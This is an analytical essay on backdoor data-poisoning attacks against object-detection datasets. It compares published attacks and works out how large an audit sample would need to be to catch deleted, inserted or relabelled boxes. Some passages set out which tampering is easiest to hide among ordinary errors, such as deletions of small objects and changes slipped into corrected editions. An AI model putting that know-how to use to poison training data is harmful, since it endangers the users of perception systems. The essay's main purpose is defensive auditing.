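The poisoning rates in these papers are hard to compare because they count different things. Chan and colleagues count images, while Luo and colleagues count objects. Shahzad and colleagues give a rate of 4 per cent for their main result, but this is a share of the 14,800 car boxes that met their conditions, not of all 35,450 boxes in their training set. The table converts each rate into a share of all boxes. For COCO, it assumes 118,287 training images with 860,001 boxes, and that 30 per cent of those boxes mark people, the same share as in the validation images.

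| Attack | Change to the labels | Stated rate | Boxes changed per altered image | Share of all boxes | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Insertion | 10% of COCO images | 1 | 1.4% | 95–96% |
| Chan and colleagues | Relabelling | 30% of COCO images | All except "person" | About 21% | 47–63% |
| Chan and colleagues | Deletion | 20% of COCO images | All "person" boxes | At least 6% | 57–80% |
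| Luo and colleagues | Box set to zero size | 5% of COCO objects | Varies | 5% | Score falls from 53–55 to 14–22 |
| Shahzad and colleagues | Resizing | 4% of eligible KITTI cars | At least 1 | 1.7% | 96% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Relabelling or deletion | 1.5% of COCO images | About 2 | 0.4% | 95% to almost 100% |
| Dunnett and colleagues | Relabelling or deletion | 50% of COCO images | 1 | At most 7% | 97–99% |
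| Liu and colleagues | Relabelling | 30% of COCO images | All except "person" | About 21% | 36.6% above earlier attacks, over all goals |
| Liu and colleagues | Deletion | 70% of COCO images | 1 to all | 10–70% | Included in the figure above |

The relabelling attack by Chan and colleagues alters three times as many images as their insertion attack, but about 15 times as many boxes. The insertion attack adds one box to each of 11,829 images, which increases the total number of boxes by 1.4 per cent. The relabelling attack changes the label on every non-person box in 30 per cent of images. Non-person boxes make up 70 per cent of the total, so this changes 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 per cent of all boxes.

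The 6 per cent for deletion is a minimum because it assumes that the altered images contain people as often as any others. The attack needs images with at least one person, so the true share is probably higher. When Chan and colleagues tried to make sheep disappear from Pascal VOC, they altered only 1 per cent of the images, and success fell to 37 per cent. They explain that the dataset contains fewer sheep than the attack needs. An attacker who wants to hide a rare class may therefore run out of boxes to delete.

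Altering a small percentage of boxes can also affect a larger percentage of images. If the 5 per cent of boxes that Luo and colleagues altered were scattered evenly over COCO, up to 31 per cent of the images would contain at least one altered box (1 − 0.95^7.3).

Zhao and colleagues altered by far the smallest share of boxes. They found 3,645 suitable pairs of objects in 1,779 images, so they changed at most 0.4 per cent of COCO's boxes if they altered one object in each pair, or 0.8 per cent if they altered both. When they tried poisoning fewer images, success rose with the poisoning rate and levelled off above 0.9 per cent of images. That is about 1,065 images and 2,200 boxes, or about 0.25 per cent of COCO's boxes, though they tested this with only one detector on one video.

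Shahzad and colleagues also tried lower rates. At 2 per cent, which is 296 boxes or 0.8 per cent of the training set, the attack had success rates of 82, 88 and 92 per cent on three sizes of one detector. At 1 per cent, success rates on another detector ranged from 31 per cent for the smallest version to 87 per cent for a larger one. The smallest dangerous number of altered boxes therefore depends on the detector. ShrinkBox recommends a rate of 10 to 20 per cent, which would be 4 to 8 per cent of all boxes. At lower rates, the detector's scores on images with the trigger and on clean images differ more.

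### Altering more images can still fail

An attacker whose poisoned labels have too little effect could try altering more labels. Dunnett and colleagues tested this with several earlier attacks and found that it often fails.

They first checked whether those attacks work as reported. On COCO, the relabelling attack by Chan and colleagues made detectors report the wrong name more than 99 per cent of the time. But for 45 to 76 per cent of the objects, depending on the detector, they also reported the right name, drawing two boxes around the same object. A car that brakes for anything labelled "person" would still be misled, but a system that looks for the original object might find it.

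The attack by Luo and colleagues made 98 per cent of objects disappear for the detector DINO, but only 44 per cent for Faster R-CNN and 29 per cent for FCOS. Faster R-CNN's score on ordinary images also fell, from 37.0 to 20.4 out of 100, which would alert anyone who tested it. Dunnett and colleagues point out that duplicate or badly placed boxes can also cause the drop in score that Luo and colleagues reported, so the drop doesn't prove that objects disappeared.

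Dunnett and colleagues then raised the poisoning rates on a traffic-sign dataset. The attack by Luo and colleagues made more signs disappear from the detectors' output, but it also made the detectors worse on ordinary images, and on FCOS it did not come close to the success of BadDet+ at any rate. With the relabelling attack, FCOS and Faster R-CNN still reported the original class for some signs even at a poisoning rate of 100 per cent. DINO and YOLOv5 learned to suppress the original class, but only when more than half of the images had been altered.

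Dunnett and colleagues conclude that deletion attacks need control over training, and that relabelling through the data alone works only on some detectors. This is somewhat too broad, because in their own tests deletion through the data alone worked 98 per cent of the time on one detector, and they didn't test the attacks by Zhao and colleagues or Shahzad and colleagues. They also had a reason to look for weaknesses in data poisoning, since their own method is meant to replace it. They give the original poisoning rate of Luo and colleagues as 25 per cent, but the rate in the 2022 paper is 5 per cent. If they used the higher figure, the attack failed on two detectors even at five times the original poisoning rate.

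Even so, the results show that a poisoner who can change only the labels takes a risk, because the victim chooses the detector and labels that work on one detector may fail on another. If the attack fails, the altered boxes are still in the file, where an auditor could find them.

### Would an inspector notice?

Shahzad and colleagues say that removed, misplaced and relabelled boxes are "strikingly detectable" by people and software, and that a quick scan of the dataset would reveal the poisoning. They argue that their own attack is much harder to see because every object keeps a box with the correct class label.

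Their evidence consists of example images. One figure shows the annotations produced by different attacks side by side. Another shows a KITTI street scene in which they reduced the area of one car's box by 34 per cent, and the change is indeed hard to spot. But they left the trigger out of that image, although it is visible in the images they used for training. They didn't ask anyone to inspect a poisoned dataset, and they didn't run software on one. They also had an interest in the comparison, since a new attack looks better if the older ones are easy to catch.

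Luo and colleagues take the opposite view of deleted boxes. They say their attack would get past a human inspector because annotators often overlook objects, especially in crowded images. They didn't test this either. The re-annotation studies support the premise that missing boxes are common, but not the conclusion that inspectors would accept these particular omissions.

Zhao and colleagues consider a customer who hires someone to label images and then audits the result. They assume that the audit would catch altered images, so their attacker changes only the labels. They tested three defences that examine the finished detector or the images shown to it. One defence checked 30 images for each attack and flagged 5 for the relabelling attack and 1 for the deletion attack. The detectors also lost less than one point of accuracy on ordinary images. This is evidence that the attack is hard to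 find after training, but Zhao and colleagues did not audit the altered labels, so their results don't show whether a reviewer would accept a pedestrian labelled "stop sign".

Part of the disagreement comes from the poisoning rates. Shahzad and colleagues were criticizing the older BadDet attacks. The relabelling attack among them altered 30 per cent of the images, so a reviewer who looked at ten at random would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one altered image (1 − 0.7¹⁰). At the 1.5 per cent that Zhao and colleagues used, the chance would be 14 per cent, and the reviewer would need to look at about 200 images to raise it to 95 per cent.

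Reviewers may also look at an altered image without noticing the change. It is easy to spot that every chair and car in an image has been labelled "person". A single missing box is much easier to overlook, and an internal audit missed one for the motorcycle that Kang and colleagues describe. Shahzad and colleagues are probably right about wholesale relabelling, and Luo and colleagues may well be right about scattered deletions. Testing this would require giving reviewers a mixture of clean and poisoned images without telling them which were which, and none of these papers reports such a test.

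### Tampered copies of public datasets

In the scenario Chan and colleagues describe, the attacker alters some images and labels in a clean dataset and puts the result online. The attacker has no access to the victim's computers and waits for someone to train a detector on the tampered copy.

If the dataset is COCO or Pascal VOC, the victim can use checksums to check whether their annotations match the official ones, without inspecting any boxes. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing one digit of one coordinate gives a completely different code. The victim downloads the annotations from the official site, then computes and compares the checksums of that file and their own copy, which takes seconds.

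If a copy of an annotation file differs from the official one, a line-by-line comparison shows where. Suppose the official file has 8,000 boxes, 800 of them wrong through ordinary mistakes, and someone has relabelled ten others in a copy. A random sample of 200 boxes would probably miss all ten, and an expert who found one would have to distinguish it from the ordinary mistakes. The comparison lists exactly the ten changed boxes, however many mistakes the official file contains, because those mistakes are the same in both files.

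Some differences are harmless, because many projects convert COCO's annotations into another format, which changes the checksum even if every box is intact. The auditor can convert the official file the same way, or match boxes by image and coordinates while allowing for rounding. The images also need checking, since most of these attacks alter both images and labels.

The comparison protects only people who make it, and a developer may be unable to if they start from a detector that someone else trained on COCO and train it further on a smaller dataset. Chan and colleagues tested this by training detectors on poisoned COCO images and then on clean images from Pascal VOC, so an auditor who checked only the Pascal VOC labels would find no poisoned labels. The insertion attack still worked 92 to 94 per cent of the time and the deletion attack 51 to 63 per cent, while the relabelling attacks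 fell to between 14 and 18 per cent.

A company that supplies a finished detector has even less need to disguise poisoned labels. In the scenarios described by Dunnett and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, the attacker trains the detector and doesn't have to show anyone the labels. That may be why these attacks can alter half or more of the images. A customer could ask for the training data, but a dishonest supplier could hand over a clean copy.

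A matching checksum also cannot show whether someone altered the labels before publication, because the official file would already contain the changes.

### When the labels are new

Ordinary annotation errors matter most for hiding poisoned labels when a dataset is labelled for the first time, because there is no earlier version to compare it with. This applies to any public dataset before its release and to much of the data that companies collect for their own products.

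A customer who sends images to a labelling company has a trusted copy of them, so a checksum will reveal whether the company has altered any it returns. This rules out attacks that need to change the images, including the published versions of those by Chan and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Shahzad and colleagues. It does not rule out label-only attacks like the one by Zhao and colleagues, who had this situation in mind.

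A single annotator would struggle to carry out even that attack. An annotator given a random 1 per cent of the images would see only about 18 of the 1,779 that Zhao and colleagues altered. To reach the 1,065 or so at which the attack's success levelled off, they would have to label about 60 per cent of the dataset. Splitting the work into small steps makes tampering harder still. COCO's workers, for example, dealt with one class at a time and didn't choose the names of the objects they outlined.

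The people who can change enough labels are those who handle every annotator's work. A reviewer may have permission to correct any box, and an engineer may merge the finished batches into one file. An outsider who steals either person's password has the same access. Checks on individual annotators would miss changes made afterward.

Labels for driving data can pass through several companies before anyone trains a detector on them. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, studied how mistakes arise and spread along this chain. They interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, including the UK. The companies included a carmaker, direct suppliers to carmakers (Tier 1) and firms that supply those suppliers (Tier 2).

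One of the Tier 2 firms specializes in annotation. Other companies use such labels to develop perception software, test it and deliver it for use in a vehicle. According to Saeeda and colleagues, each company has its own annotation tools, standards and quality checks, so an early mistake can survive training, testing and integration.

The interviews produced a list of 18 recurring problems. Some are annotation errors, such as wrong class names and badly fitting boxes. One expert said that different people label the same vehicle as a car, a truck or a van. Other problems concern how companies work together, including poor hand-offs, limited review and logging, and annotators who don't know what the labels are for.

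The missing feedback loop makes tampering harder to rule out. A quality expert at the annotation firm said that teams can't adjust their approach while they work, so they repeat mistakes. Saeeda and colleagues attribute this to weak communication, infrequent reviews and tools that don't let people trace a problem to its source. Another interviewee recalled uncertainty about whether a person on a scooter should count. Suppose a software company notices that scooter riders often have no box. The annotators may have followed an instruction to ignore them, misunderstood a rule, or never received one. If nobody passes the question back along the chain, the company can't rule out that someone deleted the boxes on purpose.

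The study is about ordinary errors and gives no evidence that anyone has tampered with automotive labels. Tampering would also have been hard to find, because the researchers dropped any problem that came up three times or fewer. The study reports no error rates, but it does support the claim that some companies lack the records they would need to distinguish sabotage from carelessness.

Once the labels arrive, the customer can create the missing trusted copy by storing the delivered file and recording its checksum. It can also require a name and a reason for every later change. If an employee then deleted boxes, someone could find the deletion by comparing the files, as with a tampered copy of COCO. This doesn't help with changes made before delivery. For those, the customer could have a second company label some of the images independently, though the two sets of labels will also differ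 because of honest mistakes and disagreements.

### Corrected editions

A corrected edition of a public dataset, such as Sama-COCO or COCO-ReM, is supposed to differ from the original. A checksum can confirm that a download matches what the publisher released, but not that the publisher made only honest corrections. Comparing the file with the original turns up too many differences to check them all by hand.

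An auditor can still sort the differences by type. Suppose a corrected edition of a dataset with 100,000 boxes adds 15,000, adjusts 20,000, deletes 500 and relabels 300. One person could check the 800 deletions and relabelings in a day or two, and any attack that relied on them would have to pass that check. Boxes that a poisoner inserted or shrank would be harder to find among the 15,000 additions and 20,000 adjustments. A poisoner who publishes a corrected edition can therefore most easily hide the kinds of change that honest correctors make most often.

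## Would the altered boxes fit within the background error rate?

In Pascal VOC, deleted boxes would be far easier to hide among the existing errors than inserted ones. Deleting one box from each of 5 per cent of the training images would raise the number of missing boxes by about a sixth, while inserting one box into each of those images would multiply the number of spurious boxes by 13. A random check of a few hundred boxes would probably expose the insertions, but exposing the deletions would require a sample of thousands of objects and a reliable figure for how many were missing beforehand.

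### 286 altered boxes in Pascal VOC

Pascal VOC's training split has 5,717 images and 15,774 boxes. Changing one box in 5 per cent of the images alters 286 boxes, or 1.8 per cent of the total. The table compares this number with the errors that Penquitt and colleagues found in the same images. As before, the stricter setting leaves out small and disputed objects.

| Change | Ordinary errors, broader setting | 286 changes add | Ordinary errors, stricter setting | 286 changes add |
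|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1,835 missing | 16% | 383 missing | 75% |
| Resizing | 1,120 loose | 26% | 644 loose | 44% |
| Relabelling | 29 wrong class | 10 times the ordinary number | 10 wrong class | 29 times |
| Insertion | 23 spurious | 12 times | Not reported | |

An auditor who counted all errors together would miss this contrast. The four kinds total 3,007 errors under the broader setting, so 286 more would raise the count by about 10 per cent whichever change the poisoner made.

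The stricter setting is the right comparison if the poisoner deletes boxes around large, clear objects. Annotators rarely overlook those, so the same 286 deletions would increase the number of such omissions by three-quarters.

Some attacks change every box in an image. At an average of 2.76 boxes per image, changing 286 images this way would alter about 789 boxes. Deleting them all would add 43 per cent to the missing boxes, or twice the ordinary number if the objects were all large and clear. Relabelling them all would produce 27 times the ordinary number of wrong class labels.

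The resizing figures cover only drastic changes, those that lower the IoU to 0.5 or less. If the poisoner shrinks a box by a third of its area, the IoU is still 0.67 and the box would not be counted. An auditor could set a stricter limit, but would then need to know how many ordinary boxes fail it, which Penquitt and colleagues' published counts don't include.

### How well does the auditor know the ordinary error rate?

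The 29 wrong names come from comparing two sets of labels. The expert's sample had one wrong name in 200 boxes (0.5 per cent), which would imply about 79 in the training split. The margin of error on that sample runs from 0.09 to 2.8 per cent, or from 14 to about 440 wrong names. The 1.4 per cent that Penquitt and colleagues report would imply about 220. The 286 relabelled boxes could therefore be anywhere from two-thirds of the ordinary number of wrong names to 20 times that number.

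The count of spurious boxes is less uncertain, because reviewers looked at every original box that had no counterpart. Even if the 22 doubtful boxes they accepted were also spurious, the total would be 45, and 286 insertions would still be about six times that number.

The deletions look smaller against a more thorough count of missing boxes. The comparison implies that 10.4 per cent of visible objects had no box, but the experts' search found that 18.6 per cent had none. At that rate, the training images would have about 3,600 missing boxes, and 286 deletions would increase that number by only 8 per cent.

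Relabelling everything would give the auditor a better baseline. In Pascal VOC, the training images were missing 1,835 boxes and the validation images 1,819. If someone had deleted 286 boxes from the training images alone, the training count would have been 2,121, which is 302 more than the validation count. Chance typically produces a difference of about 60 between two such counts (√(1,835 + 1,819)), or somewhat more if the missing objects cluster in a few images, so a gap of 302 would be suspicious.

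Comparing error rates to detect tampering requires a second set of images that the auditor trusts and that closely resembles the first. The comparison would work less well in KITTI, where the two splits already differed without any known tampering, with 55 and 67 missing objects per 100 boxes. Relabelling every image is also expensive, so most auditors would check a sample instead.

### How large a sample would reveal the deletions?

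If the comparison's figures are exactly right, the training images show 17,609 objects, 15,774 with a box and 1,835 (10.4 per cent) without. Deleting 286 boxes would raise the number without a box to 2,121, or 12.0 per cent of the 17,609 objects.

The auditor draws a random sample of objects and raises the alarm if too many have no box. The sample should be large enough to limit the chance of a false alarm on untampered data to 5 per cent and the chance of missing the deletions to 20 per cent. Statisticians call this a one-sided test with 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. The required sample size, *n*, follows in four steps.

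1. Without tampering, the share of missing objects in the sample varies around 0.1042 with a standard deviation of √(0.1042 × 0.8958 / *n*), or 0.3055 / √*n*. Setting the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above 0.1042 gives a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.
2. After the deletions, the share varies around 0.1204 with a standard deviation of 0.3255 / √*n*. To exceed the alarm level 80 per cent of the time, this average must be 0.842 standard deviations above it.
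3. The gap between the two averages is 286 / 17,609, or 0.01624, and must equal the sum of those distances: (1.645 × 0.3055 + 0.842 × 0.3255) / √*n*, or 0.7766 / √*n*.
4. So √*n* is 0.7766 / 0.01624 = 47.8, and *n* is about 2,300.

The calculation approximates the variation between samples with a bell curve. *Sample sizes required*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, uses the same approximation for this kind of test.

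A sample of 2,300 objects corresponds to about 740 images. The published expert review covered nearly as many objects (2,072). A review of that size, limited to the training images, would detect the deletions about 77 per cent of the time.

Smaller samples are much less likely to reveal the deletions. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) examined how dataset creators check their labels and found that 64 of 80 error rates came from inspecting only part of the data. It recommends checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it has fewer. An auditor who checked 500 objects would notice the deletions only a third of the time. In a worked example from NIST, 13 per cent of a sample of 200 items are defective. The lower limit on the true rate is 9.6 per cent, so the sample doesn't rule out a true rate of 10 per cent.

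Searching 740 images by hand is practical. The annotators Penquitt and colleagues hired took an average of 1.29 seconds to check one Pascal VOC image for one class, so a single pass through 740 images for all 20 classes would take a little over five hours.

The assumption that the natural rate is known exactly is harder to meet. If the auditor has to estimate it from a clean dataset of the same kind, they need about 4,700 objects from each dataset, by the standard formula for comparing two samples. They must also search both datasets equally thoroughly. An auditor who searched as carefully as the experts would find 18.6 per cent of objects missing in untampered data. Compared with the 10.4 per cent from the relabelling, that is a rise of 8 percentage points, five times what the deletions would cause, and the auditor might accuse an innocent annotator.

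Missing boxes also tend to cluster, so ten objects from one image provide less information than ten from different images. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, therefore advise sampling whole images instead of single boxes. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of objects per image and *r* is the correlation between them. With 3.1 objects per image and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the sample size rises from 2,300 objects to about 3,200.

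Another correction favours the auditor. The sample covers 13 per cent of the objects, and the auditor checks none of them twice, so the sampling error is smaller than the formula assumes. Correcting for this alone reduces the 2,300 to about 2,000. Klie and colleagues recommend an exact calculation whenever the sample exceeds a tenth of the data.

The auditor can also count only omissions of large, clear objects. The natural rate then falls to 383 in about 16,200, and checking some 560 objects is enough to notice 286 deletions of that kind. Counting each class separately also helps if the poisoner deletes boxes from just one. The relabelling raised the number of people from 5,019 to 5,660, so at least 11.3 per cent of people had no box. Deleting 286 more boxes around people would raise this to 16.4 per cent, which an auditor could notice by sampling about 270 people. An auditor who doesn't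 know the class in advance has to test all 20, with a stricter alarm level for each to avoid false alarms. They would then need to sample about 570 people, or roughly 1,700 objects of all classes.

### Insertions and relabelling need smaller samples

The auditor can look for insertions by checking existing boxes instead of searching images. The untampered training split has 23 spurious boxes among 15,774, so a random sample of 300 boxes would contain about 0.4 spurious ones on average. After 286 insertions, there are 309 spurious boxes among 16,060, and a sample of the same size would contain about 5.8 on average.

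If the auditor raises the alarm at three or more spurious boxes, the risk of a false alarm is about 1 per cent and the chance of noticing the insertions is 93 per cent. Annotators in the Pascal VOC relabelling took 1.84 seconds on average to judge a box, so one person working at that speed could finish in about nine minutes. A careful auditor would take longer, but still far less time than searching for deletions would take.

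Relabelling would be just as easy to notice if the training split had only 29 wrong names. The average number of wrong names in 300 boxes would rise from 0.6 to 6.0, and an auditor who raised an alarm at three or more would have a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. But if the true error rate is the 0.5 per cent that the expert observed, the false-alarm rate is 19 per cent. If it is 1.4 per cent, the false-alarm rate is 79 per cent, so an auditor who trusted the lowest published error rate would report tampering in most clean datasets.

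These calculations also assume that the auditor never misjudges a box, which may not hold in practice. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) describes a test in which experts inspected 16 poisoned datasets, each with 10 per cent of its data altered. They mistook 9.13 per cent of clean samples for poisoned ones, and against some attacks they missed at least 85 per cent of the poisoned samples.

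If an auditor wrongly rejected 9 per cent of good boxes, a sample of 300 would produce about 28 rejections before the insertions and 33 after. Such a count typically varies by about five by chance, so the insertions would be hard to notice. The auditor's actual error rate should be lower, because judging whether a box contains a dog is easier than judging whether a sample is poisoned. A second person could also check each rejected box.

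### Accepting or rejecting a batch

An auditor may be able to decide whether to accept the labels without knowing the exact error rate. Factories use acceptance sampling to make this decision about deliveries. They inspect a random sample and reject the whole batch if the sample contains more than a fixed number of faults. Klie and colleagues apply this method to annotations.

The buyer first chooses an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, then sets the risk of rejecting a good batch and the risk of accepting a bad one. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on the method, gives 5 and 10 per cent as the respective standard values.

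In the Pascal VOC example, a good batch has 23 spurious boxes in 15,774 and a bad one has 309 in 16,060. Klie and colleagues describe a search for the smallest suitable sample, which starts by tolerating no faults. Under that rule, the auditor could check at most 35 boxes without rejecting good batches too often, but would have to check at least 119 to catch bad ones often enough, so no sample size works. If the auditor tolerates one fault, the maximum rises to about 245 and the minimum to about 200. The auditor can therefore check 200 boxes and reject the batch if two or more are spurious. For the deletions, keeping the same risks of rejecting a good batch and passing a bad one would require checking about 3,200 objects.

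The choice of limits matters more than the saving in sample size. In one example, Klie and colleagues treat an error rate of 2 per cent as good and 5 per cent as unacceptable. These limits are reasonable for ordinary quality control, but only 1.9 per cent of boxes are spurious after the 286 insertions, so an auditor using these limits would accept the tampered labels at least 95 per cent of the time. To catch the insertions, the auditor would have to set limits that reflect how rare spurious boxes normally are.

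The auditor can often stop early by checking items one at a time and deciding after each whether the evidence is strong enough. Klie and colleagues simulated this on a collection of news sentences in which 6.4 per cent had errors, with limits of 1 and 3 per cent. Reaching a decision took 92 sentences on average, compared with 585 for a single fixed sample. The saving was much smaller (462 reviews on average instead of 682) for a collection of film reviews with an error rate of 2.0 per cent, which lies between the limits. Both tests used text, and neither involved deliberate tampering.

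If sabotage is possible, the auditor should also choose the sample only after receiving the final file, because anyone who knew in advance which images the auditor would check could avoid altering those images.

### COCO and KITTI

The contrast between deletions and insertions is weaker in the other two datasets. The table shows how much one change in each of 5 per cent of the images would add to the ordinary errors. The KITTI figures for missing boxes, loose boxes and wrong names count objects that are at least 25 pixels tall and outside the "don't care" regions. The other figures use the broader setting, except those for spurious boxes, which count the boxes reviewers rejected by hand.

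| Dataset | Changes | Deletion | Resizing | Relabelling | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, training | 286 | +16% | +26% | +990% | +1,240% |
| KITTI | 374 | +20% | +8% | +39% | +147% |
| COCO, validation | 250 | +1.5% | +3% | +98% | +25% |

In KITTI, insertions would still more than double the number of spurious boxes, from 255 to 629. But a sample of 300 boxes would contain 4.7 spurious boxes on average instead of 1.9, so the auditor would need a larger sample than in Pascal VOC. To notice the deletions, the auditor would have to check roughly 3,200 objects. Relabelling would be harder to notice in KITTI than in Pascal VOC because annotators often confuse cars with vans.

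COCO already has so many errors of each kind that none of the four changes would more than double their number. Reviewers rejected 1,020 of the original boxes as spurious, so 250 insertions would increase that number by only a quarter. A sample of 300 boxes would contain on average 10.3 spurious boxes instead of 8.3, a difference that chance could easily produce. The comparison found 254 wrong names, and relabelling would nearly double that number. If the expert's 3 per cent is closer to the truth, there are about 1,100 wrong names and relabelling would add only 23 per cent.

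Deletions are still easiest to hide in COCO. 250 deletions would increase the number of missing boxes by 9 per cent, counting only large, clear objects. A poisoner would alter the training images, which are 24 times as numerous, but the percentages would be the same if the error rates are. At the broader setting's rate of missing boxes, detecting the deletions in the training images would take a sample of about 56,000 objects. Annotators working at the speed of those who relabelled COCO would need about 300 hours to check the necessary images once for all 80 classes. Detecting the insertions would take a sample of about 4,100 boxes.

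Published attacks on COCO differ in the same way. The insertion attack by Chan and colleagues adds about half as many spurious boxes as COCO already contains. Their relabelling attack adds seven times as many wrong class names as COCO already contains, even by the expert's estimate. If the label-only attack by Zhao and colleagues alters one box in each pair, it renames fewer boxes than are already misnamed, by either estimate.

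## Do the altered boxes look like ordinary mistakes?

In KITTI's training images, only about one in 18 missing boxes belongs to an object at least 40 pixels tall. A large, plainly visible car without a box is therefore more suspicious than the overall error rate suggests, although annotators do miss some. A pattern of missing boxes can be stronger evidence than a single one. If every image with some unusual feature lacks the same kind of box, chance is unlikely to be the cause, but an annotator's habit or a badly written rule can have the same effect as an attack.

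### Which objects annotators miss

The table shows how the missing boxes that Penquitt and colleagues counted are distributed by object height, at a vote threshold of 0.5.

| Images | Any height | At least 25 pixels | At least 40 pixels | Share at least 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, training | 17,371 | 3,579 | 944 | 5% |
| KITTI, training, outside "don't care" | 4,933 | 1,441 | 425 | 9% |
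| COCO, validation | 16,219 | 7,224 | 3,182 | 20% |
| Pascal VOC, training | 1,835 | 1,004 | 597 | 33% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 1,242 | 1,002 | 582 | 47% |

The other kinds of error are less concentrated on small objects. In COCO, 51 per cent of loose boxes and 68 per cent of wrong class names are on objects at least 40 pixels tall. In Pascal VOC's training images, the shares are 70 and 93 per cent. So an auditor can treat a missing box on a large object as unusual, but not a wrong class name on one. The matching rules cause part of this difference, because small boxes less often reach the IoU required for a wrong name to count.

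Height is only one thing that makes an object easy to miss. Penquitt and colleagues describe many of the missing objects as partly hidden or densely packed, but don't count these objects separately. *Universal Noise Annotation* (2023), which simulates annotation errors to test detectors, also links missing boxes to small and crowded objects.

The annotation company Kognic had two groups of annotators label the same 3,000 driving images. The vast majority of the differences concerned small, distant objects, according to Kognic's *Why more training data cannot make up for poor annotations*. The two groups rarely disagreed about what was directly in front of the car.

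### How suspicious is a large missing object?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. Here the auditor has found an object without a box, and the evidence is that the object is at least 40 pixels tall. The ratio is the probability that an object would be that tall if someone had deleted its box, divided by the probability that it would be that tall if an annotator had overlooked it.

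If a missing box is an ordinary mistake, the probability that its object is that tall is 19.6 per cent in COCO, as the table above shows. If an attacker deleted the box, the probability depends on how the attacker chose boxes. For illustration, we assume that half of all boxes are on objects that tall. If the attacker ignored size, the probability is then 50 per cent, and the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.196, or about 2.5. If the attacker deleted only boxes of that size, the ratio rises to its maximum of 1 / 0.196, or 5.1, which doesn't depend on the assumed 50 per cent.

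| Images | Ratio if half the deleted boxes are that tall | Ratio if all are |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, training | 9.2 | 18.4 |
| KITTI, training, outside "don't care" | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| COCO, validation | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Pascal VOC, training | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Cityscapes, validation | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The second row applies to KITTI. The dataset's annotators drew no boxes in the "don't care" regions, so an attacker has no boxes to delete there.

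Suppose someone deleted one box from each of 299 KITTI training images, 5 per cent of the 5,984. Outside the "don't care" regions, the deletions would make up 299 of 5,232 missing boxes, or 5.7 per cent. If all the deleted boxes were on objects at least 40 pixels tall, they would make up 299 / (425 + 299), or 41 per cent, of the missing boxes of that size.

That figure applies only if the dataset was tampered with. If the auditor believed beforehand that one dataset in a hundred had been tampered with in this way, the chance that a single large missing object was deliberate would be about 0.7 per cent. One such object is a reason to look more closely, but nowhere near enough to accuse anyone.

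The evidence gets stronger if the object is also isolated and fully visible. For example, if one in five of the large objects that annotators overlook fits that description, and all of those the attacker omits do, the ratio for KITTI rises fivefold, from 11.6 to 58. The one in five is a guess, and an auditor would have to sort a sample of ordinary omissions by hand to measure it.

### Which wrong names look innocent?

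Whether a relabelled box looks like an ordinary mistake depends more on the original and new labels than on the object's size. Annotators confuse cars with vans and chairs with couches. The label-only attack by Zhao and colleagues relabels people as stop signs, a mistake an annotator probably wouldn't make more than once or twice.

Ambiguous objects are uncommon. Penquitt and colleagues collected at least 11 votes on the class of each box, and two or more classes tied for first on 350 of 56,067 boxes in COCO (0.6 per cent) and 30 of 65,711 in KITTI (0.05 per cent). The ties included cars that could be vans and people who could be riders.

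No study discussed here measures how many boxes in a detection dataset could carry a false name without looking odd. But Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured something similar for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes used in image classification research. They took each training image of one class, imagined it with the name of another, and looked at its 20 nearest neighbours, the images that a program trained without labels represented as most similar. They counted the false label as ordinary if at least half of those neighbours already had the new name.

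Of the 5,000 dogs, 265 could pass as cats by this measure, more than for any other pair of classes. Only 82 cats could pass as dogs. The count was zero for 29 of the 90 ordered pairs, including trucks passing as deer. The attack that Dey and Islam studied changed 1,500 labels, more than five times the number of dogs that could pass as cats. They point out that the true number of inconspicuous candidates could be higher, because false labels on similar images can make each other look normal.

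Annotators are probably less likely to confuse a person with a stop sign than a dog with a cat. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023), a paper on image classification, argues that wrongly labelled poison is generally easier to defend against because an inspector can see that the image and label disagree. But the inspector can't tell from the disagreement alone whether an attacker or an annotator caused it.

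### A test for shared features

Luo and colleagues explain that a detector can learn to react to a trigger only if the training data connects the trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants. In most published attacks, the altered labels therefore appear in images that contain the trigger. Ordinary mistakes should not be more common in images with a small patch in the corner, so an auditor can look for features that nearly always come with an error.

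Suppose the auditor has relabelled Pascal VOC's training images and knows which objects have no box. By the comparison in the previous section, that is 10.4 per cent of them. The auditor lists a million features and checks, for each one, whether the objects in the images that share it lack a box. A list that long needs only 1,414 simple attributes, such as "wet road" or "red object", because they form about a million pairs.

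Eight images are then enough to raise an alarm, if each contains the feature and an object without a box:

1. If every object has a 10.4 per cent chance of lacking a box, independently of the others, the chance that eight particular objects in eight images all lack one is 0.104⁸, or about 1.4 in 100 million.
2. A million features give a million opportunities for such a coincidence. The expected number of coincidences is at most 1,000,000 × 0.000000014, or 0.014.
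3. The chance of even one false alarm can't exceed that expected number. It is therefore at most 1.4 per cent, below the usual limit of 5 per cent.

With seven images, the same calculation gives 13 per cent, which is too high. The number of images required rises with the background error rate, to ten at the 18.6 per cent that experts found in Pascal VOC and to 15 at the 31 per cent that the comparison implies for COCO. Five images are enough if the auditor considers only large, clear objects, which lack a box about 2.4 per cent of the time.

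If the feature also appears in some images that nobody altered, nine out of ten objects must lack a box, or 13 out of 20. The published attacks alter hundreds or thousands of images, so they would easily exceed these numbers.

The first of the calculation's two assumptions is that the auditor can list the feature. A white square is easy to describe, but an auditor may not think to list a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Dey and Islam used a trigger that changes most pixels by no more than 6 steps on a scale of 255.

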